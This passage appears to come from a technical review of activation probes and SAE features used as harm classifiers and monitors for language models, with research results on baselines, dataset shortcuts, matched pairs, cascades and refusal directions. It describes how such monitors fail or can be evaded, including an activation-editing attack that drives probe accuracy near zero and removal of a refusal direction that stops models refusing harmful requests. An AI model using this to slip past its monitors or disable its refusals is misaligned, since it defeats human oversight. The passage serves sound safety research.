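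In the study, the SAE classifiers usually outperformed both a bag-of-words classifier and a probe on the raw activation of the last token. The bag-of-words classifier counts words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and ignores their order. The comparison with the probe is uneven because the SAE classifier used features from every token, while the probe used only the last token's activation. The SAE classifier's advantage over the probe could therefore come from using every token and have little to do with the features.

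### Stronger baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations.

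They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improves test results for a researcher who always uses whichever method does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should overfit less. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, classes that made up only 5% of the data, and data with up to half the labels wrong. On average, SAE probes did not improve results in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

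Kantamneni and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. When all methods read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probe use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the raw activations a comparable method, an attention probe, which learns one vector q for deciding which tokens matter and another, v, for what to look for in them:

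score = Σ_t α_t (h_t · v), where α_t = exp(h_t · q) / Σ_s exp(h_s · q)

The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks (although the paper mentions 60), so they rest on few cases. Still, they plausibly explain Gallifant and colleagues' result, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison used only single-token baselines. In their tests, binarising the features did not help significantly.

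### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful requests in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent and added several jailbreaks to the harmful prompts. They also made difficult harmless examples by keeping a harmful text but asking for something innocent, such as its word count. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

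A dense probe, trained on the full raw activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more basic failure when they tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions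 explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of the DeepMind report that its experiment does not really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give a better classifier, because nothing guarantees that a classifier using a few concepts will generalise better than one using the whole activation. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose or exclude features based on their meaning. A co-author of the report replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them. Marks's point matters for judging what SAEs have learned, but an operator who only needs a harm score still has little reason to prefer an SAE-based classifier.

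The DeepMind researchers found SAE features useful for checking their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without an SAE, by looking at the tokens to which a plain probe gave the highest scores.

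An AUROC of 0.999 also does not guarantee good results on other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Personal information at Rakuten

The strongest practical result in favour of SAE features comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which Goodfire wrote with the Japanese technology company Rakuten, describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Rakuten wanted to remove this information before processing the messages further.

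For privacy reasons, the developers could not train on real messages, so they trained the detectors on examples written by language models and tested them on real messages. The system runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and classifies each token from the strengths of 32,768 SAE features. Probes on these features found more of the personal information in real messages than plain probes on raw activations, and they lost much less accuracy between synthetic and real data. Attention probes on raw activations fell between the two.

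Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the changes in other studies. Its SAE was also relatively small, which may have reduced feature splitting. Its probes labelled individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The SAE probes did not beat the activation probes in tests on English alone, so language may be an important part of the explanation. A change in the data cannot be the whole explanation, because SAE probes performed worse than dense ones under the changes that Kantamneni and Smith tested.

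Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, as a text classifier for the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that an operator can add more probes to the same model at almost no cost, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs further training or a second classifier beside it.

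The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself had 51% when prompted to do the same task as a judge. The activations contained much more information than the model's answers revealed. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the judge had only instructions, so the gap reflects training as well as access to the activations. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using SAE features.

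Larger judges were about as accurate as the probe. Goodfire estimates that the probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1. Most of this saving comes from using a small model, and probes on raw activations would save about as much.

### Tracing a changed score to its causes

An SAE classifier can reveal why a score changed. If a linear classifier gives feature f the weight w_f, and rewording a prompt changes the feature's strength by Δz_f, then

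change in score = Σ w_f Δz_f

Suppose a request scores 1.5 and the classifier flags anything above 0. Someone then adds a fictional setting to the request. A "violence" feature with a weight of 2 falls by 0.6, which lowers the score by 1.2. A "fiction" feature with a weight of −0.5 rises by 1.0, which lowers the score by another 0.5. The new score is −0.2, so the classifier no longer flags the request, and an operator can see that the fall in the "violence" feature caused most of the drop.

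In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) studied how changes to prompts shift features in 27 SAEs for eight models. They added irrelevant context to 1,000 prompts, changed the format around them, or made small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 SAEs, changes to context and format shifted features more than small edits did.

They also built safety classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they looked for up to 20 features that moved strongly and in the same direction in at least four of five variants. On new variants, these features made up 43% of the total size of all features' effects on the score in Gemma and 56% in Llama.

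Mei and Ma then tried to predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong after rewording. Predictions based on the original score's distance from the threshold had AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.901 for the two models. Adding the effects of the selected features raised these to 0.935 and 0.958. An operator could use these predictions to find prompts that need a second check. A dense probe may be just as sensitive to context, but it has only a single direction, so it doesn't provide a comparable list of named causes.

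### Probes built for deployed models

The probes that Google and Anthropic have described for their own services give a single harm score. Kramár and colleagues tested several designs for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first row below shows a text classifier, which is Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to look for such requests. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary prompts | False positives, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
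|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

The weighted error covers these and several other tests. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real traffic is harmless. The best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the rolling-window probe missed twice as many disguised attacks.

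Simple probes failed on long prompts because they were trained only on short ones and averaged over too much text. The long test prompts had a mean length of over 900,000 tokens, so a harmful request of 20 tokens would make up about one part in 45,000 of the average. Scoring a prompt by only its highest-scoring tokens solves this problem but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but also wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless ones.

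The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked well, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

### Running costs and cascades

GAVEL's detector adds 0.21 milliseconds per token to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B takes on a single graphics card. It uses about 150 megabytes of memory. For a 2,000-token answer, the detector adds about 0.4 seconds to a total of about 64 seconds. These figures exclude the one-off work of writing texts and training the detector.

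SAE features take more computation than a plain probe. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe does 4,096 multiplications, while Goodfire's SAE encoder does about 134 million. That is under 2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model does for one token, so an SAE adds little computation if the monitored model is already producing the activations. Rakuten's system also has to run Llama 3.1 8B, which takes far more computation than the SAE.

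Cascades save the most compute. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues accept prompts that score below a lower threshold, flag those above an upper one and send the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error margins overlap.

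The reported cost of such a cascade is about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all. The reported figure is lower, so it must come from a different setting or from a cascade that mostly passes on shorter prompts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed to protect its Claude models against requests about weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier version, a small language model screened all traffic and sent about 10% to a larger one. The small model accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it processed all the traffic.

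The newer version uses a linear probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a language model for the second. It takes an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and less than a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on all traffic. Replacing the first stage alone, even with a probe that took no compute, would cut the total only to about a quarter of the earlier cascade's, so the second stage must also use less compute per input or process fewer inputs.

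In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original classifiers. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real violations, so its false positive rate could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and text classifiers worked better together than separately, apparently because they pick up partly different signals.

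Savings depend on how often the first stage gives an uncertain result. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a cascade kept 99% of the judges' AUROC while sending them 35% of cases. The researchers chose the probe and the operating point using the test results, so a new system might do worse. They also found that processing a prompt for the probe took about 1.2% as long as generating a response and having a model judge it. That timing used a different judge, so the two figures can't be combined into a single estimate of savings.

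### Rounding errors

The same text does not always produce exactly the same activations, because computers round the results of arithmetic and adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether changing the batch size and numerical precision alters probes' classifications. He trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews and spam. When the probes were applied to activations from the prompt, 0.076% of their classifications changed. With 32-bit precision and only the batch size varied, none changed in 201,960 comparisons.

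Verdicts changed more often, in 2.8% of cases, when the probes read text that the model was generating, mainly because rounding had changed the text itself. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of cases, even though the model always chose the most likely next token. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text differed, but in only 0.12% to 0.15% of cases where it was the same.

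Overall accuracy hides most of these changes because they largely cancel out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts one example at a time. His experiments did not cover harm detection or SAE features. A TopK SAE might be somewhat more sensitive, since a tiny change can decide which of two nearly equal features it keeps. GAVEL's rules could also be more sensitive than a probe that averages over tokens, because a single token can switch on an element.

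## Checking that a factor tracks harm and not wording

If harmful training texts also differ from harmless ones in length, punctuation or vocabulary, a detector of those differences can score almost as well as a detector of harm.

### Shortcuts in common datasets

Many studies take their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A classifier that checks only a prompt's final punctuation can tell the two sets apart with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation from both sets.

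Length is a weaker clue. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) ranked prompts from the same two datasets by token count and got an AUROC of 0.688. Vocabulary is a much stronger clue. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained one classifier on weighted word counts and another on short strings of letters. The classifiers separated AdvBench prompts from unrelated harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, respectively.

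A probe that reaches 0.99 on such data therefore does barely better than a word count. It may still have learned something about harm, but this test can't show that it has.

### A matched pair

A better test uses hard negatives, harmless texts that share the features a shortcut would rely on. The strictest version is a matched pair, in which a harmful and a harmless request have the same topic and nearly the same wording. Here is an invented pair, with an easy negative for comparison and invented scores from a detector with a threshold of 3.9:

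| Request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a text message from a bank that gets customers to type their password into a fake page | Yes | 7.0 |
| Write a text message from a bank that stops customers from typing their password into a fake page | No | 6.2 |
| Suggest a vegetarian dinner for four | No | 0.9 |

The first two requests are each 18 words long and differ in three words. The detector looks perfect when tested only against the dinner request. The second request shows that it may be responding to mentions of banks, passwords and fake pages.

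The same test applies to a named factor. A detector for "threaten" should fire on "Pay today or the police will arrest you" but not on "Even if you don't pay today, the police will not arrest you". GAVEL's detector learns each element mainly by contrast with texts for the other 22 elements, such as those about taxes or purchases. Few of those texts are near misses, so good results on the training texts are weak evidence that the detector can distinguish pairs like this one.

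How hard it is to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones also depends on the detector. XSTest is a public set of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, with harmful prompts for contrast. Prompt length barely separates the two groups (AUROC 0.534). At a 1% false positive rate, the text classifier ShieldGemma caught only 15% to 31% of harmful prompts when XSTest supplied the harmless ones. Yet Llorente-Saguer's probes separated harmful prompts from XSTest slightly better than from Alpaca. A plausible reason is that the activations reflect a prompt's topic, which is innocent in "kill a process" despite the alarming word. A matched pair of prompts removes the difference in topic as well.

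### Schwarz's 450 pairs

Schwarz built 450 matched pairs in English. Language models drafted them, and he reviewed and labelled every candidate by hand. Each pair contains a harmful request, for something that would help cause harm, and a harmless request for legitimate work on the same subject, such as analysis, moderation or prevention. The main test used 70 pairs in ten categories, and three further sets of 43, 120 and 217 pairs served as checks.

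He then computed a difference-of-means direction from unrelated harmful and harmless prompts in each of five models. He set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts from the original source and applied the same direction and threshold to the pairs.

| Model | AUROC, unrelated sources | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs where the harmful half scored higher | Harmless halves flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
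| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 69% |

The probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful halves, but also most of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, so a team that used XSTest as its only hard test would have thought the probes were ready for use.

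An earlier version of the paper reported a larger fall in AUROC, to between 0.590 and 0.690, for the three smaller models on 163 pairs. On 70 of those pairs, chosen because a text classifier could tell the two halves apart, AUROC was between 0.656 and 0.819. The size of the fall evidently depends on the choice of pairs, but AUROC fell for every model in every set.

The harmful request in each pair usually scored higher than the harmless one, so the probes picked up some of the difference in intent. But topic affects the score more than intent does. Suppose the harmful and harmless bank requests score 7.0 and 6.2, while a harmful and a harmless request about burglary score 5.1 and 4.5. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful burglary request also flags the harmless bank request. Across the two pairs, the AUROC is 0.75. Choosing a new threshold doesn't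 solve this. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probes detected more than vocabulary. The word and letter classifiers fell to AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the same pairs, well below those of all the probes.

### Whether better probes solve the problem

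Schwarz also trained logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier on the original data. These classifiers flagged far fewer harmless halves (0% to 21%) but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

A method called whitening did much better. It divides out the ordinary variation in activations before comparing the means:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies within each group and how the entries vary together. Suppose the group means differ by (3, 4), and the entries vary independently with variances 9 and 1. The weights are then 3/9 = 0.33 and 4/1 = 4, so the score depends almost entirely on the second entry. If the first entry varies mainly with topic, this weighting reduces the influence of topic on the score.

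With whitening, the probes flagged 94% to 97% of the harmful halves of the pairs in the main set and 16% to 26% of the harmless halves. On the other three sets, they flagged 81% to 91% of the harmful halves and 5% to 14% of the harmless ones. These figures cover only the three smaller models. They may also be optimistic, because Schwarz chose the method after seeing that it ranked the pairs well. The whitened probes were trained on a different, more varied collection, with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

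Ordinary classifiers trained directly on matched pairs scored highest, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs from the main set and 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. Balani and Panda's probes, trained on XSTest in English, likewise reached 0.997 and 0.998 in two models, but they lost much of their accuracy in low-resource languages.

However, a word-count classifier trained on Schwarz's pairs also reached 0.955. Although the pairs were written to remove shortcuts, they must contain a new one in the wording of the harmless halves, perhaps because these so often ask for analysis or prevention. Adding the activation classifier's predictions to those of a text-only classifier did not measurably improve the results. When GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, checked the pairs, it agreed with 94% of the labels but judged the two halves to have the same form of request in only 72% of pairs.

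Schwarz concludes that probes of this kind detect broad risk but can't be relied on to judge context. That is fair for probes trained on unrelated sources, as most have been, but too strong for activations in general, given how well the whitened probes did. Combining factors gave mixed results. A fixed rule that checked for a typical form of request and harmful content together in the first eight tokens did no better than guessing. A small recurrent network that combined each token's similarity to 43 categories of request reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, but it was trained on matched pairs. He did not test sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and all his prompts were single requests.

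### Scores at a 1% false positive rate

Llorente-Saguer compared several detectors on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts and reported how many of the harmful prompts each caught while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. The first three rows are averages over 12 models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the other rows are for published safety classifiers.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
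|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Direction scored by angle | 0.962 | 61% |
| Latent Guard (activation probe) | 0.959 | 58% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 93% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The first detector starts from the difference of means and then adjusts the direction w to increase

U(w) = average of σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ))

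over all pairs of a harmful activation xᵢ and a harmless activation xⱼ. This is a smooth version of AUROC, because each term is close to 1 when the harmful item scores well above the harmless one. The adjustment raised AUROC by only 0.007 but caught nine more harmful prompts in every hundred.

The choice of token and prompt format mattered as much. In the four instruction-tuned models, the share caught rose from 81% with the largest value over all tokens of the plain prompt to 91% with the last token of the prompt in the model's chat format. The two best text classifiers still did better than the average probe.

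One per cent of 750 prompts is seven or eight, so each of these figures depends on a handful of unusually high-scoring harmless prompts.

### Held-out sources, repeated requests and shuffled labels

Testing on a dataset not used in training catches many shortcuts, because a new dataset rarely has the same quirks. Llorente-Saguer trained only on AdvBench and Alpaca. With Alpaca as the harmless comparison, average AUROC fell modestly, from 0.992 on new AdvBench prompts to about 0.96 on two other harmful datasets. This test can still miss a shortcut that the datasets share, such as the alarming words in most collections of harmful requests.

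Li and colleagues tested classifiers on 800 requests from an outside dataset. Their activation probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, while a word-count classifier trained on the same data had an AUROC of 0.61. The probes must have learned something beyond vocabulary that carried over to the outside dataset.

Splitting data at random can also put the same request in both the training and test data, so a detector can score well by remembering it. This could happen with one of Li and colleagues' datasets, which had 1,000 rows but only 700 distinct requests. In a later study, the researchers kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split. Schwarz did the same with the two halves of each pair. Separating them would probably lower the detector's score, because a detector that remembered the harmful bank request from training would be more likely to flag its harmless twin.

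Retraining the detector on shuffled labels checks the procedure. The detector should then score about 0.5 on held-out items, since there is nothing to learn. A clearly higher score points to a leak or a faulty evaluation. The check matters because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 200 training examples perfectly, even when their labels are random. But it can't detect a shortcut such as punctuation, because shuffling also breaks the link between punctuation and label.

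The simplest control for length is to train a classifier on length alone. In one test by Li and colleagues, where the prompts changed the persona of the conversation, an activation-based detector seemed to do better than a text-based one. In Llama, the activation detector's AUROC was 0.728, but response length alone gave 0.995. The activation detector beat the length baseline in only one of four models (Mistral), by 0.025.

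Another check is to change the wording but keep the meaning. Li and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in 820 prompts, and AUROC fell by only 0.007. However, the prompts in one scenario were numbered like test questions, and the numbers happened to correlate with the labels. The rewriting left the numbers in place, so a detector that relied on them would have passed.

Schwarz tried a harsher change, inserting a space between every two letters. Qwen 2.5 32B still identified the harmful request in a pair in 98% of trials, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732. The probe read only the first 64 tokens, and every spaced-out request was longer than that, so part of the drop may come from missing text.

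### Removing or adding a direction

All of these tests ask whether a score goes together with harm. They do not show whether the model *uses* the direction that the score measures. To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running and see what happens to its output. For a direction v of length 1, the two basic interventions are

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v) v

addition: h′ = h + αv

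where α sets the strength of the change. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 5) has a score of 7.0. Ablation subtracts 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

In the best-known example, recounted by Llorente-Saguer, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in 2024 whose removal stopped models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is evidence that the direction affects refusal. An AUROC could not provide that evidence, because a direction that merely tracked full stops could separate the datasets just as well, even though removing it would be unlikely to change what the model refuses.

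An effect on refusal does not show that the direction represents harm, because a model can refuse less and still carry the information that a request is harmful. Llorente-Saguer tested publicly available models that had lost much of their tendency to refuse after others removed the refusal direction. His detectors recognised harmful prompts in these models with AUROCs within 0.003 of those for the original models.

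The lack of an effect is just as hard to interpret, because the same information can exist in several directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the direction he had computed from the last token and trained new detectors on what remained. Detectors that read the last token lost 0.19 to 0.40 in AUROC, while those that used the largest value over all tokens of the plain prompt lost at most 0.01. So if removing a "threat" feature leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the model may be using another copy of the information.

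Interventions can also do unintended damage. Removing a direction might stop a model from giving harmful answers by making it worse at answering anything, and adding a large multiple of it can produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. A convincing test needs to show that the model keeps its unrelated abilities and that changing random directions by the same amount has less effect. Matched pairs are still needed, because a model could decide whether to refuse using a direction that tracks "dangerous topic" rather than harm.

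### The eleven gates

Li and colleagues combined many of these checks into a list of eleven "gates". They fixed the thresholds in April 2026, before the final runs, and applied the list to detectors for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The first eight gates concern prediction, and the last two concern causal claims. The obfuscation gate has no pass threshold.

| Gate | Requirement | Result |
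|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples show the intended concept, with few duplicates and balanced categories | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The best layer lies between 25% and 80% of the way through the model | Passed |
| Shortcut | Rewording lowers AUROC by less than 0.15 | Passed |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Passed |
| Length control | AUROC changes by at most 0.05 when the harmless items match the harmful ones in length | Partial |
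| Natural distribution | AUROC is at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial: passed 4 benchmarks, 4 untested |
| Input only | The probe beats a classifier using only the model's input embeddings by at least 0.10 | Passed |
| Permutation | AUROC is between 0.45 and 0.55 after shuffling the labels | Passed |
| Obfuscation | Report the loss under an attack on the activations | Reported only |
| Triangulation | Three intervention methods agree | Failed in all four models |
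| Specificity | Removing the direction preserves other abilities | Llama passed, Qwen3 failed, two untested |

The data gate exists to prevent a mistake that has already happened once. A fault in the researchers' software filled the training set with placeholder text, and the detector reached a perfect AUROC by recognising the placeholders.

Some of the passes are weaker than they look in the table. The input-only gate passed because the probe's lead was large enough in most cases, though not all, and the permutation result held in 12 of 16. The shortcut gate did not detect the question numbers. More seriously, no gate requires matched pairs, and the four benchmarks that failed to load included XSTest and OR-Bench, which both test harmless requests that sound harmful. The detectors could therefore have passed every completed check and still flagged most of the harmless halves of Schwarz's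 pairs.

For the obfuscation gate, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows the probe and can edit the activations directly. A 20-step attack pushed AUROC almost to zero in all ten combinations of model and random seed tested, so nearly every harmful item scored below the harmless ones. But six of the ten detectors already had an AUROC below 0.5 on the items used for the attack before it began. An ordinary user, who can only type text, also could not edit activations in this way.

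The specificity results are also less clear-cut than a simple pass or fail. In Llama, removing the direction barely changed the general knowledge score (61.0% before and 61.4% after) and raised the mathematics score from 76% to 81%. Qwen3 failed because its mathematics score fell from 25% to 22%, but that is a difference of three answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. Even before the intervention, Qwen3 scored zero on coding and 10.6% on the four-option knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%, so something was probably wrong with the test set-up.

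### Why the three interventions disagreed

The triangulation gate rests on a sensible idea. If a direction really influences a model, different ways of intervening should find that it matters most for the same prompts. Li and colleagues used three methods:

- Steering adds the direction found by logistic regression and measures the change in output.
- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if one replaced activations from one run with those from another.
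- One-dimensional distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a single direction along which swapping activations between prompts changes the output as intended.

Each method gives every prompt an effect size. The researchers ranked the prompts by effect and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks and n the number of prompts, then, when there are no ties,

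ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose steering ranks four prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 and DAS ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If attribution patching ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences from steering's ranking add up to 10, so ρ = 0. The gate requires ρ to be at least 0.6 for all three pairs of methods.

Steering and DAS agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.80 in Llama, 0.64 in Mistral, 0.58 in Gemma and 0.44 in Qwen3. Attribution patching agreed with neither. Its correlations with them ranged from −0.20 to 0.05, so the gate failed in all four models.

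Li and colleagues do not explain why attribution patching disagrees with steering and DAS. One guess is that attribution patching is inaccurate here, since it estimates effects from gradients and such estimates can be poor when the change is large. Another guess is that it measures something different, since replacing activations changes more than one direction. Steering and DAS both move activations along a single direction, so some agreement between them is expected and is only weak evidence that either is right.

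The gate itself may be miscalibrated. The researchers originally planned to compare probes, SAE features and attribution patching. Four days after finalising the plan, they replaced two of these methods because the outputs were not comparable, but they kept the threshold of 0.6. In a later check on prompts held out from training, interventions changed refusal rates by 71 percentage points in Llama and 46 in Gemma, even though the three methods had failed to agree in both models. The gate therefore needs recalibrating before a failure can count against a direction.

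## Recognising a harmful request and predicting a harmful response

A probe that passes those checks can recognise harmful requests, but models refuse many of them. Predicting a harmful response also requires information about whether the model will comply.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat models receive each instruction inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when these tokens were missing. The decision to refuse therefore seemed to form at these tokens, after the model had read the whole request.

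To test this, they compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. At each position, they located two groups, harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and checked which group the model's mistakes were closer to. At the instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had answered were closer to the harmful group, and harmless ones that it had refused were closer to the harmless group. At the template token, the pattern reversed, and instructions grouped by whether the model had refused or answered them.

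The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which harm and refusal should lead to opposite answers. They described a request to the model, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No":

| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
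|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the bomb example, which is the most informative, adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm. That would be unexpected if the direction represented harm. A reader on LessWrong objected that this "No" is an answer, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words typical of refusals.

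Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a problem with the grouping experiment. The experiment used runs without the closing template tokens to determine which instructions a model answered at the instruction token, but models often write incoherent text when those tokens are missing. In Llama-3-8B, removing the tokens raised the number of harmful instructions apparently answered from 39 to 226, but the share of these replies that complied fell from 88% to 10%. Mishra and colleagues kept the full template in their tests of 15 models and still found that the instruction token mostly reflects the request, while the template token mostly reflects the model's decision.

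Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares a prompt's activation h at the instruction token with the harmful and harmless means, μ⁺ and μ⁻, and averages the difference over all layers:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

A score of zero or more counts as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard was 75% accurate on requests that had persuaded Qwen2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for the text classifier Llama Guard 3. This seems to be strong evidence that a model can recognise harm in a request it still answers, but the 75% figure does not measure how many harmless requests with similar wording Latent Guard would flag.

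### How the comparator changes the result

Li and colleagues measured how well probes recognise harmful requests and predict unsafe responses. Their main comparison used four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and a mix of harmful and harmless requests, some framed as part of an evaluation. The probes read only the prompt for both tasks. The judges, which are text classifiers trained to assess safety, read only the prompt when identifying harmful requests, but read both the prompt and the response when identifying unsafe responses.

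| Target | Probe AUROC | Comparator | Comparator AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.98 | Highest score from three judges | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| Harmful request | 0.98 | Best single judge, ShieldGemma | 0.965 | +0.018 |
| Unsafe response | 0.83 | Highest score from three judges | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Unsafe response | 0.83 | Best single judge, Granite Guardian | 0.842 | −0.010 |

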